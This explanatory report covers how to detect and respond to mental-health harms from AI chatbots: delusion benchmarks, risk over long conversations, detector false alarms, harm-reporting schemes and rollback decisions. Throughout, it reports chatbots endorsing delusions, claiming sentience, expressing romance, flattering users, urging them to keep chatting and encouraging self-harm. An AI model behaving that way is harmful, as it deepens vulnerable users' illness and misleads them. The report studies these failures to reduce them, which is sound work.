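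Average risk rose as the conversations went on, and it rose fastest with users who had signs of mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four trajectories: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and escalation followed by recovery. Two conversations could therefore end with similar risk scores after very different histories. In another experiment, when the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously worrying reply with a calmer one, its next five replies were also somewhat safer, which suggests that catching a problem early is worthwhile.

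However, the simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so some of the rise came from users pushing harder rather than from conversation length. The claim of clinical validation also needs caution. The automated scores had a correlation of 0.49 with individual clinicians' ratings, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians, but this comparison mainly shows how much the clinicians disagreed.

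Long conversations don't make every model worse. 404 Media reported on an April 2026 study in which researchers tested five models with an invented user who showed signs of delusion. The safer models became more cautious as the chats went on. In OpenAI's own 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave worse answers as conversations got longer, but the October version stayed fairly steady. Companies can evidently reduce the effect of length, which is a good reason to measure it separately for each version.

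### How recent models score

The table gives some *DelusionEval* results as percentages of replies. Each column covers one behaviour and uses excerpts chosen for it, so the figures don't measure how often that behaviour happens in ordinary use.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
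| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

Moore and colleagues picked these excerpts because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so comparing with the bottom row exaggerates every model's improvement. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and it also did much better when rerun. GPT-5.4 should therefore be compared with the rerun of GPT-4o, and the fall from 36.7% to 1.2% is still very large.

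A single overall score would hide important differences, because a model can avoid saying harmful things and still be of little use to someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies, a lower rate than Claude Opus 4.7, but it discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%.

In the *Nature Medicine* audit, which used older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk score and Grok 4 the highest. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and was one of two Claude models that judged the replies. When Weilnhammer and colleagues retested it with an OpenAI model in both roles, its score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a ten-point scale. That was still below the 3.0 scored by GPT-5, which came second, but they didn't retest GPT-5 this way, so the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

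Other tests produce more alarming totals. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases of harm into 2,160 scenarios and used them to test four models. A language model rated 37% of the replies as making the situation worse. But the rater judged each reply without the earlier conversation, and the simulated user's decline followed clinical stages of illness. The result is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for estimating how often chatbots do harm.

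The companies have released newer models since these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on every safety test of its replies to challenging prompts. Some of these tests used conversations in which no single message revealed the danger. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models, and long exchanges about as well as the model before it. Both companies designed and graded their own tests.

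Tests of a model can also miss how the product behaves, because outside researchers usually reach the model through a programming interface that leaves out the app's instructions, memory and safety filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations through both the interface and the ChatGPT app and found large differences. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers avoided this problem by opening accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds, some linked to a parent's account. This takes far more work per conversation, but it tests the product a teenager would use.

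### Most flagged users would be false alarms

Suppose a company wants to find users who are in a psychotic or manic crisis, and that OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% a week is correct. Its detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 9,993 | 10,623 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 989,307 | 989,377 |
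| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 630 of the 10,623 flagged users, about 6%, are in crisis. The detector classifies about 99% of people correctly, but so many people are not in crisis that the 1% of them it wrongly flags far outnumber the real cases. With 800 million weekly users, it would flag about 8.5 million people a week, about 8 million of them wrongly.

A second check would reduce the number of false flags. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the others. That would leave 567 real cases and about 500 false ones, so a little over half of the flags would be correct. But the company would then miss 133 of the 700 people in crisis instead of 70. The calculation also assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated, when both might wrongly flag a novelist whose character hears voices.

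False flags can hide a trend, though companies sometimes suggest that individual mistakes matter less if they only want to follow one. If crises in this example rose by 10%, from 700 to 770, total flags would rise by only about 62, or 0.6%. If a new model changed users' writing style and the false-flag rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, there would be about 1,000 extra flags with no extra crises. A company therefore needs to have people check a fresh sample of conversations after every update, including some that the detector did not flag. Stanford University likewise recommends manual review and open methods for any estimate that uses a language model as the judge.

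### Beliefs, checking and decisions

Nearly all these tests are designed to detect crises or attachment. An epistemic effect, such as users gradually ceasing to check facts, could reach many more people without any of them needing medical care. Four indicators might detect such an effect, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Agreement with false claims is the best-supported measure. A company can write questions that contain a known error, have a simulated user insist on it for 50 turns and record when the model agrees. Experiments with real people have also shown that agreeable chatbots make users more certain. But this measure misses the harm found in Chandra's mathematical model, where true facts can mislead a user if the chatbot reports only those that suit her. It would therefore be useful to also track the share of replies on disputed questions that mention at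 least one fact against the user's view.

Rising certainty is harder to see in a transcript. A user might write "I'm sure now" because she is convinced or because she wants to end the discussion. Morrin and colleagues therefore recommend asking users directly. Psychologists have established ways to ask people how certain they are, and the experiments on political opinions used such questions before and after a chat. A program that estimated certainty from the messages alone would first have to be tested against people's own answers.

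A company can count how often a user opens links to sources, but a low count wouldn't prove that she is gullible. She may look in a book, ask someone or already know that the answer is right. The company would learn more by occasionally testing whether volunteers notice a few deliberate errors, which it would correct straight afterwards. The earlier experiment with 2,784 participants similarly measured whether people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions. Nobody seems to have validated a version for everyday chatbot use.

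Researchers have measured on a large scale how users depend on a chatbot for decisions, but they have not compared this dependence with later outcomes. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for users who handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Some had Claude write romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked permission for everyday choices with phrases such as "can I" and "tell me what to do". Conversations with such signs had higher rates of apparent harm, which supports using the signs as warnings.

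The indicator should count decisions that depend on the user's own values, such as whether to leave a partner, and measure how often the user acts on the chatbot's answer without adding anything of their own. Asking for advice isn't a problem in itself. A user loses nothing important by letting a chatbot plan a train journey, and may be better off having it explain a tax form than guessing.

Sharma and colleagues also found that a company's training signals may not correct this. They tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. Its developers had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that took more of the decision away from the user. A company that tracks only users' ratings and its own reward scores could therefore miss growing dependence.

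### Comparing one version with the next

Newer models are often safer, but not always, so a company that assumes each upgrade is an improvement could miss a rise in harmful replies. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32% of the time, and its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

How large an improvement looks also depends on how a company measures it. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that after an update to GPT-5, the share of unsatisfactory answers on a set of difficult mental health conversations fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. In live conversations the drop was 65%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable answers. All three measures showed improvement, but publishing only the first would make the update look much more effective than publishing only the last.

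Test results and measurements from live use sometimes differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares test results with early live measurements from A/B tests on users. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the tests but clearly better with real users. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed slightly worse in both, though the live result was uncertain. OpenAI explains that its tests use very long conversations in which an older model has already behaved badly, while live measurements cover whatever users talk about. A company needs the tests to see how a version behaves in the worst conversations, and the live measurements to see how common bad replies are.

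Anthropic uses a similar test, in which a model continues a conversation that an older Claude handled badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. The test measures how well a model recovers a conversation that has already gone wrong, which matters to someone deep in a delusion when the model is updated, but it doesn't measure how likely the new model is to start a delusion.

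Live comparisons of behaviour are also much easier than comparisons of illness, which would take millions of users per version. If a risky behaviour appears in 1.5% of replies, detecting a 10% rise, to 1.65%, would take roughly 110,000 replies per version, or somewhat more because replies to the same user resemble each other. A large company could collect that many within minutes and withdraw a bad version long before it had enough evidence about users' health.

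### The heaviest users

Averages mostly reflect people who use a chatbot briefly, for example to get a recipe, so they can hide the risk to heavy users. Suppose each reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of confirming a delusion. A ten-reply test would catch this about 1% of the time, but someone who receives 1,000 replies in three weeks has a 63% chance of seeing at least one such reply (1 − 0.999^1,000). The real risk is probably higher, because bad replies come in clusters. When Akpinar and colleagues ran their detector on the *DelusionEval* conversations, a reply urging the user to stay was about seven times as likely as usual if the previous reply had done the same. Some of that clustering must reflect the topic, since some conversations were romantic throughout.

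Companies should report results separately for the top 1% and top 0.1% of users by time spent, and for people whose use has recently risen sharply. Heavy users will include programmers, students and people who can't leave home, and many of them will be fine, so outcome measures matter most here. A company could ask a sample of heavy users about sleep and friendships and compare their answers with those of similar people who use the product less.

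The company would also have to keep track of users who leave. Lucy Deane and Edward Merewether both had this problem when they studied asbestos factories, because the sickest workers had already left. If a heavy user goes into hospital or throws away her phone, she is missing from the next week's figures, so heavy users as a group may look healthier just as one of them becomes seriously unwell. A company could instead choose a group of users at the start of each quarter and follow all of them, including those who stop using the product.

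### Privacy

The most serious objection to monitoring is the risk to privacy. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and monitoring could expose these to the company's staff, hackers or a court. With a detector like the one above, most of the people exposed wouldn't be in crisis.

Akpinar and colleagues propose four safeguards. The detector should read only the chatbot's replies. Companies should test it on artificial or donated conversations, so that staff needn't routinely read customers' chats. They should encrypt the results, limit access and delete them when they are no longer needed. They shouldn't use a flag to judge any individual.

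These are sensible defaults, but they protect less than they seem to. Chatbots often summarise what a user has just said, so a reply can reveal nearly as much as the message it answers. A rule against judging individuals would also forbid counting flags per account, the only measure that might have shown the alleged rise in flags on Adam Raine's account. A company could run two separate systems. One would produce only totals for each model version, without names. The other would automatically count danger signs within each account, and people would see a conversation only if someone's life seemed to be at risk.

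The account system can be useful without reporting anyone. OpenAI already gives ChatGPT warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. If a warning is wrong, the user gets a more cautious answer, which is much less intrusive than a stranger reading her messages.

Protecting privacy also limits what researchers can learn. Anthropic's researchers, for example, couldn't follow any user from one conversation to the next. The *DelusionEval* team removed names from its 20-message excerpts with software and then by hand. It kept longer stretches private because it found that it couldn't reliably anonymize them, although researchers most need long conversations.

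The best way around this is to ask for volunteers. Morrin and colleagues suggest inviting patients to donate their transcripts and, with their consent, linking these to health records. Researchers would work in a secure system that stores names separately from the conversations. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and someone having a delusion may be unable to consent. A company could partly solve the consent problem by asking users while they are well and checking later that they still agree.

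## What can reports from users, families and clinicians add?

Users, their families and their doctors often know things that a chat log leaves out, such as a lost job or a stay in hospital. Medicines regulators have collected this kind of information since the 1960s. They have found it useful for noticing unexpected harms but poor for measuring how common those harms are.

### From a suspicion to a signal

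After the thalidomide disaster, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark were the first countries to set up spontaneous reporting of drug reactions, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. "Spontaneous" means that nobody is following a chosen group of patients. Somebody notices a problem and decides to report it. What happens next varies by country, but the usual steps are:

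1. A doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine caused a reaction and fills in a form. They don't have to prove it.
2. Staff at a national centre look for duplicates and code the report in standard terms. "He thinks the neighbours are filming him" becomes "persecutory delusion", so that a computer can count it with similar reports.
3. Software searches for a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often.
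4. Experts read the reports behind the unusual number and decide whether it is a signal worth investigating.
5. Investigators use trials, health records or a new study to find out whether the drug causes the reaction.

Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed patients with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers later analysed VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine reactions, and found that the extra risk was limited to younger men. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have identified this group sooner.

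Collecting reports achieves little if nobody looks for patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analyzing them in aggregate. OpenAI's support team similarly handled Allan Brooks's report of psychological harm as one customer's problem to answer.

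### How many cases go unreported?

Researchers can estimate under-reporting by following patients closely and comparing the reactions they find with those that people report unprompted. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, did this for two eye medicines by comparing reactions per 10,000 daily doses in each dataset.

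Reporting systems usually miss most drug reactions. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance* cites a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%. The median for serious reactions was similar, at 95%. In Canada, only 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Some hospitals do much better, such as an Australian centre where doctors had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

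If 94% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 17 cases (1 ÷ 0.06). At 82% it represents about six, and at 98% it represents 50. A hundred reports could therefore represent between about 560 and 5,000 cases. Multiplying chatbot reports by 17 would be wrong because nobody has measured how many chatbot harms go unreported, and some reports will describe illnesses that the chatbot didn't cause.

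People fail to report drug reactions because they don't know about the reporting scheme, find it difficult to use, think the reaction is minor or fear the consequences, according to *Pharmacovigilance Insights into Ibuprofen’s Neuropsychiatric Safety*. A change in any of these can raise the number of reports even if the number of reactions stays the same. For example, if the share of reactions that people report rises from 6% to 12%, the number of reports doubles.

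### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators often lack a denominator for the reports they receive, but they can instead compare reports with other reports. The table uses invented numbers for version A of a chatbot.

| | Mention delusions | Mention only other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots and versions | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

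(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,200) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

Delusions are three times as common among reports about version A as among all other reports. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. This is a good reason to read the 30 reports.

Version A's ratio of three doesn't mean that its users are three times as likely to have delusions. Suppose version A has 50 million users and the other versions have 50 million between them. Version A then has 0.6 reports of delusions per million users, half the others' rate of 1.2. Its ratio is high only because its users complained much less about everything else.

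The ratio also can't detect a harm that all chatbots share. If delusions made up 15% of the reports about every version, the ratio would be 1, no matter how many people were ill. Robert Kehoe's comparisons of lead workers had the same flaw.

Publicity can push the ratio in either direction even when no one's health has changed. Suppose a newspaper describes a man who became deluded while using version A, and 30 more people then report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Version A now has 60 such reports out of 230, or 26%, and the ratio rises to 5.2. If the newspaper had instead written about a billing error, and 400 customers had reported that, the original 30 reports of delusions would be 5% of 600. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear.

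*Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, changes in the law and how new a drug is among the influences on reporting, and says that nobody can separate their effects on the total number of reports. An analyst can at least recalculate the ratio using only the reports that arrived before the newspaper story, and if it was already 3 by then, the story can't be the reason.

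### What 185 accounts add

In August 2025, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* collected cases of harm from news media and academic databases. It described the collection as "necessarily anecdotal", because nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. That month the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbots, began gathering accounts through a form on its website.

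In September 2026, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London published an analysis of these accounts, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. They started with 237 responses and removed those that were duplicates, were inappropriate or had too little detail to use, which left 185. Users wrote 95 of these, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Two clinicians read each account and recorded what it described.

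They judged that 102 accounts, or 55%, described delusions. In about half of these, the chatbot had supported the beliefs. More than half of all the accounts mentioned isolation, 21% a hospital admission and 17% the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide.

The accounts from users differed greatly from the accounts by people close to them:

| Feature | Users' own accounts (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
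|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

Loss of insight means someone can't recognise that their beliefs may be part of an illness. A man who is sure ChatGPT has chosen him to save the world has no reason to fill in a form about psychological harm. He is more likely to send the company a grateful email, as some users did in March 2025. A scheme that accepts reports only from users will miss many people while they are most unwell, and they may report only after they recover, if they recover at all.

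Users were far more likely than their families to report that the chatbot had encouraged harm, probably because they had read the conversations. Families may see only changes in behavior, such as a son no longer coming down to dinner.

Each account in the table usually concerns a different person, so differences between users and relatives aren't necessarily disagreements about the same case. Families may also be more likely to write about the most severe cases. Some of the differences probably come from the form, which asked relatives directly whether the person had become isolated but didn't ask them about earlier diagnoses. Only 9% of relatives' accounts mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of users' accounts. Relatives were also more likely to describe what seemed to be a first episode of mental illness (59% against 32%), but this is hard to interpret because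 the form didn't ask them about earlier episodes.

Only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a usable date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April and gave ChatGPT a memory of earlier chats the same month, but they add that the pattern may only reflect growing use. The survey's timing could also have produced it. The form was open from August 2025 to early February 2026, so people who fell ill in 2023 were less likely to come across it, and people who fell ill in January 2026 had hardly any time to respond. Even a constant rate of harm could therefore look like a peak in the middle of 2025.

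Nobody checked the accounts against medical records, and everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had done harm. The 55% is therefore a share of the people who came to a support group's website, and can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users have delusions. The clinicians also found delusions hard to judge from short descriptions. The two readers agreed in 71% of cases, and a third settled the rest. A person whose account doesn't mention insomnia may still have slept badly.

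Morrin and colleagues call the results "preliminary signal detection", which is a fair description. The head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, and two other co-authors receive OpenAI funding for separate research, so the team has links to both sides of the dispute. The study's most useful result for designing a reporting scheme is the gap between what users reported and what their families reported.

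### Counting news stories

Chatbots have no official reporting scheme, so people who want to know whether harm is increasing often turn to AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, typically about events in the news. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gathers news articles automatically. Both cover every kind of AI. For example, Dai and colleagues mention an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software, which concerns police conduct more than a fault in the software.

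These databases favour sudden, dramatic events that journalists cover in English. They tend to miss slow or private harm, such as a man gradually losing touch with his friends. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) adds that a raw count of incidents can't separate how often harm occurs from how many people use the product and how readily people report problems.

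They suggest starting with a precise question that specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe (SORT). In their example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations each year a chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

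They found 8 matching incidents in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Many entries covered the same event or lawsuit, or discussed chatbots' failings in general. After removing these, they were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025, too few to establish a trend.

A language model estimated the number of harms in each matching entry in the AI Incident Database, and the estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two general entries, one of them about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

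Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated the harm from other sources, including OpenAI's figures, surveys and web traffic:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the share of conversations that went wrong nearly halved. This pattern is called "mitigating", because use is growing but each use is becoming safer. With uncertainty taken into account, the weights were 59% for "mitigating", 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating", in which use is growing and each use is becoming more dangerous.

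The estimated improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% after that. OpenAI measured these rates on conversations it chose because they were challenging, so the rates for ordinary conversations were probably lower. The researchers applied the same rates to every other company's chatbot. Their calculation is therefore weak evidence that chatbots in general became safer, though it is easy to see which numbers should be replaced. They accept that measuring such private harms requires surveys and company data, because incident reports will never capture enough of them.

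Social media is another informal source. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Anyone watching the forum could have noticed this almost immediately. This change in how people used the product was not evidence of harm, but OpenAI could have used it to decide what to start asking about, roughly a year before the sycophantic update.

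### Extending the Yellow Card to chatbots

Britain has an official route for some of these reports. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects suspected reactions to medicines, has a separate service for software and AI. Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* reports that the regulator wants family doctors to use it when an AI tool makes a mistake, for example in summarising an appointment.

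For patients, the scheme covers mental health technology only if it counts as a medical device. NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies* explains that products claiming to diagnose or treat a condition can count, while others are classed as wellbeing or lifestyle products. An AI therapy chatbot can qualify, and MHRA's *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* uses such chatbots as an example of how serious incidents could happen. The scheme may therefore cover a small therapy app but not ChatGPT, even if both give the same bad advice. The United States has a similar gap. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the FDA does not regulate chatbots, despite their wide use in healthcare.

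Au Yeung and colleagues want to adapt the Yellow Card scheme to cover mental health harms from AI. They argue that the necessary knowledge is scattered. Doctors see the patient but not the model, companies have the conversations but little clinical training, and regulators can act but have no signal to act on. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) call for a public register where health professionals, users and families could report harm.

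Providing a reporting form won't be enough. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025, *Digital Mental Health Technology*) spoke to 200 people, including patients, teenagers and professionals, for research commissioned by the MHRA. Most users said they wouldn't report harm from a mental health app because they didn't know how to, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. Many would just stop using the app. Few had heard of the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the doctors, thought of it unprompted as the place to report an app.

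People who send a Yellow Card also receive no treatment or compensation in return. Humphreys and colleagues compare reporting to giving blood. Someone who wants an apology or their money back will go elsewhere, so the scheme has to appeal to people's wish to protect others. Participants suggested that apps should ask users from time to time whether anything was wrong and link to the Yellow Card if the answer was worrying. This would probably bring in many more reports than a government website, but the company whose product is under suspicion would have to cooperate.

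Clinicians also need to be told that the Yellow Card scheme already covers AI medical devices. Many don't know this, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. On 10 September 2026, a national commission recommended monitoring such devices throughout their working life and letting the public search for incidents involving them, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also wanted improvements to the Yellow Card, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government has not yet responded. The proposals concern AI in healthcare, so they might not cover general chatbots even if all of them were adopted.

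Either the company or an outside body could run a reporting scheme. Dai and colleagues note that a company knows exactly when it changed its model and can withdraw a bad version, but it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body can put pressure on the company but can't see much beyond the reports. The best arrangement is probably for an independent body to receive the reports and for companies to give it version histories and user numbers, voluntarily or by law. The user numbers would supply the denominator that the proportional reporting ratio lacks.

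Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised data on harmful and borderline cases with researchers and health authorities. Comparing the harmful cases with the borderline ones, in which worrying use did not end in reported harm, would help researchers see what was different about the people who came to harm.

A scheme like this would be best at catching unusual, specific patterns. If 40 families who have never met report that the same version of a model told a relative to stop taking psychiatric medication, someone should look at that version the same day. The scheme would be much worse at detecting a slight rise in something as common as depression. Most reports would be minor or mistaken, and staff would have to read enough of them to find the serious, accurate ones.

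### What a useful report contains

The Human Line Project's form for relatives asked which chatbot the person had used but not which version. It had one question about timing, "When did this happen?" A support group can't be expected to design a form for epidemiologists, but an official scheme should ask for more:

| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| App, model and version, and whether memory was on | Linking the case to a particular product and update |
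| Dates of first use, heavy use, first symptoms and any crisis | Finding out whether the use or the symptoms came first |
| What the chatbot wrote, in the reporter's own words | Grouping similar cases |
| Hours of use, especially at night, and changes in sleep | Identifying heavy users and another possible cause |
| Earlier diagnoses, medicines, drug use and recent upheavals | Judging other explanations |
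| What happened afterwards, including any time without the chatbot | Measuring severity and recovery |
| Who is reporting, and what they saw for themselves | Separating users' accounts from relatives' |
| Consent to share chat logs, and a way to make contact | Checking the account and removing duplicates |

Few users know which version of a model they were talking to, and companies sometimes change a model without renaming it. The form should therefore include the date of the conversation so that the company can identify the version from its records. Doctors could collect many of the other details by taking what Au Yeung and colleagues call a "technological history", a set of questions about chatbots asked alongside the usual ones about alcohol and drugs. Doctors would also ask whether the patient had given the chatbot a name, fallen in love with it or let it influence important decisions.

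A frightened parent is unlikely to complete a long form. The first report could include only the app, the approximate time, what happened and contact details, and a trained member of staff could call later for the rest. These calls would cost more than an online form, but they would also let staff ask every relative about any earlier illness the user had.

The chat logs are the most valuable part of a report and the hardest to obtain. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) describes an invented patient, Nico, who confides in a chatbot after leaving hospital. When his family raises the alarm, his doctors can't see what he told the chatbot or how it replied. A relative's concern shouldn't be enough to open someone's private conversations, and Nico may be too ill to consent. The scheme could accept the family's report without the logs and ask the company to preserve them,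 so that Nico can decide whether to share them once he is well enough.

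## When should a signal lead to action, and who should decide?

A distressed parent's report or a rise in replies that endorse delusions rarely proves that a chatbot is doing harm, but someone still has to decide how to respond. As with the smoke alarm, acting can be right even when the warning is probably false. The more harm an action would prevent and the smaller its downsides, the less likely the warning has to be true to justify it.

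### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a warning is true, C the cost of acting on it, and H the harm that acting would prevent if it is true. The company pays C whether or not the warning is true. If it does nothing, the average cost is pH. Acting is therefore better when:

pH > C, or p > C ÷ H

If a rollback causes 1 unit of harm and would prevent 20 units if the warning is true, the company should roll back when the chance that the warning is true is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. For warnings with a 10% chance of being true, nine in ten rollbacks would be responses to false alarms, but the rollbacks as a whole would still prevent more harm than they caused.

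C has to include what users lose from the step, such as a source of comfort, as well as the company's expenses. H includes only the harm that the step would prevent. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 restored a version that was also sycophantic, so it prevented less harm than a return to an older model might have.

The threshold also depends on who calculates it. A rollback loses the company customers and takes up staff time, while users suffer most of the harm. If the company counts only the 2 units it expects to lose through lawsuits and bad publicity, its threshold rises from 5% to 50%. Its staff could calculate honestly and still act far too late, which is a strong reason not to leave the decision entirely to them.

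### Cheap steps, waiting and unknown sizes

Steps that impose little burden need little evidence. If a reminder to take a break imposes a burden of 0.05 units and would prevent 5 units of harm if the warning is true, a 1% chance that it is true is enough. Reversible steps also need less evidence, because the company can undo them once it learns that the warning was false. Switching off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations for one month, while researchers check a suspected problem, is much less of a burden than removing it for good.

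Waiting can be sensible if it brings information. Suppose a warning has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is true, users would suffer 20 units of harm spread evenly over ten weeks. A rollback would mean a loss of 1 unit, and a one-week investigation would show whether the warning is true. If the company waits and the warning is true, users suffer 2 units of harm that week and the rollback then adds a loss of 1. The average loss from waiting is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 units, compared with 1 unit for rolling back immediately.

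If 12 of the 20 units of harm would occur in the first week, waiting would lead to 0.1 × (12 + 1) = 1.3 units of harm on average. In that case, the company should roll back first and investigate afterwards. Waiting also has no value if nobody is investigating, as when the US Public Health Service never continued its 1925 study of leaded petrol.

Often nobody knows the cost (C) or the harm (H). If C is between 0.5 and 2 units and H is between 10 and 100, the threshold could be anything from 0.5% to 20%. A warning with a 30% chance of being true justifies action across that whole range, and one with a 0.1% chance doesn't justify it anywhere in the range. If the chance is between 0.5% and 20%, the company can try to narrow the estimates or choose a step with a lower cost.

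The threshold for acting on a signal should be based on the average harm if the hazard is real, not the most likely harm. Suppose a real hazard has a 90% chance of causing 5 units of harm and a 10% chance of causing 200. The average is 24.5 units, so a preventive step with a downside of 1 unit is worth taking when the probability that the hazard is real exceeds about 4%. Using the most likely figure, 5, would raise that threshold to 20%.

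This method can be abused, because anyone can justify almost any restriction by imagining a large enough harm. People who propose a step should therefore give evidence for both the size and the probability of the harm, and look just as hard for ways the step could hurt users.

### A ladder of responses

A company that can only ignore a warning or withdraw its product will usually ignore the warning. Intermediate steps let it respond to weaker evidence. In the following proposal, the deadline for each step starts when someone requests that step.

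| Step | Example | Who can order it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Read the conversations and rerun tests on that model version | Any safety or support employee | Start within one working day, first findings within a week |
| Warn | Tell users and doctors about a suspected problem | Head of safety | Three days |
| Limit a feature | Switch off memory or shorten conversations | Head of safety | 24 hours |
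| Roll back | Restore a version that doesn't have the problem | Head of safety | 48 hours |
| Withdraw | Stop offering the model or the app | The board or a regulator | Two weeks, with limits in place meanwhile |

The deadlines are judgements, but they are realistic. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took only about 24 hours from start to finish.

Each step should also be better than the one below it, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose limiting a feature costs 0.4 units and prevents 10 if the warning is true, while a rollback costs 1 and prevents 20. The rollback costs an extra 0.6 and prevents an extra 10, so it is the better choice only if the warning has more than a 6% chance of being true. If withdrawing the product costs 6 and prevents 30, it costs 5 more than the rollback and prevents 10 more, so the company should withdraw it only if the warning is more likely than not to be true.

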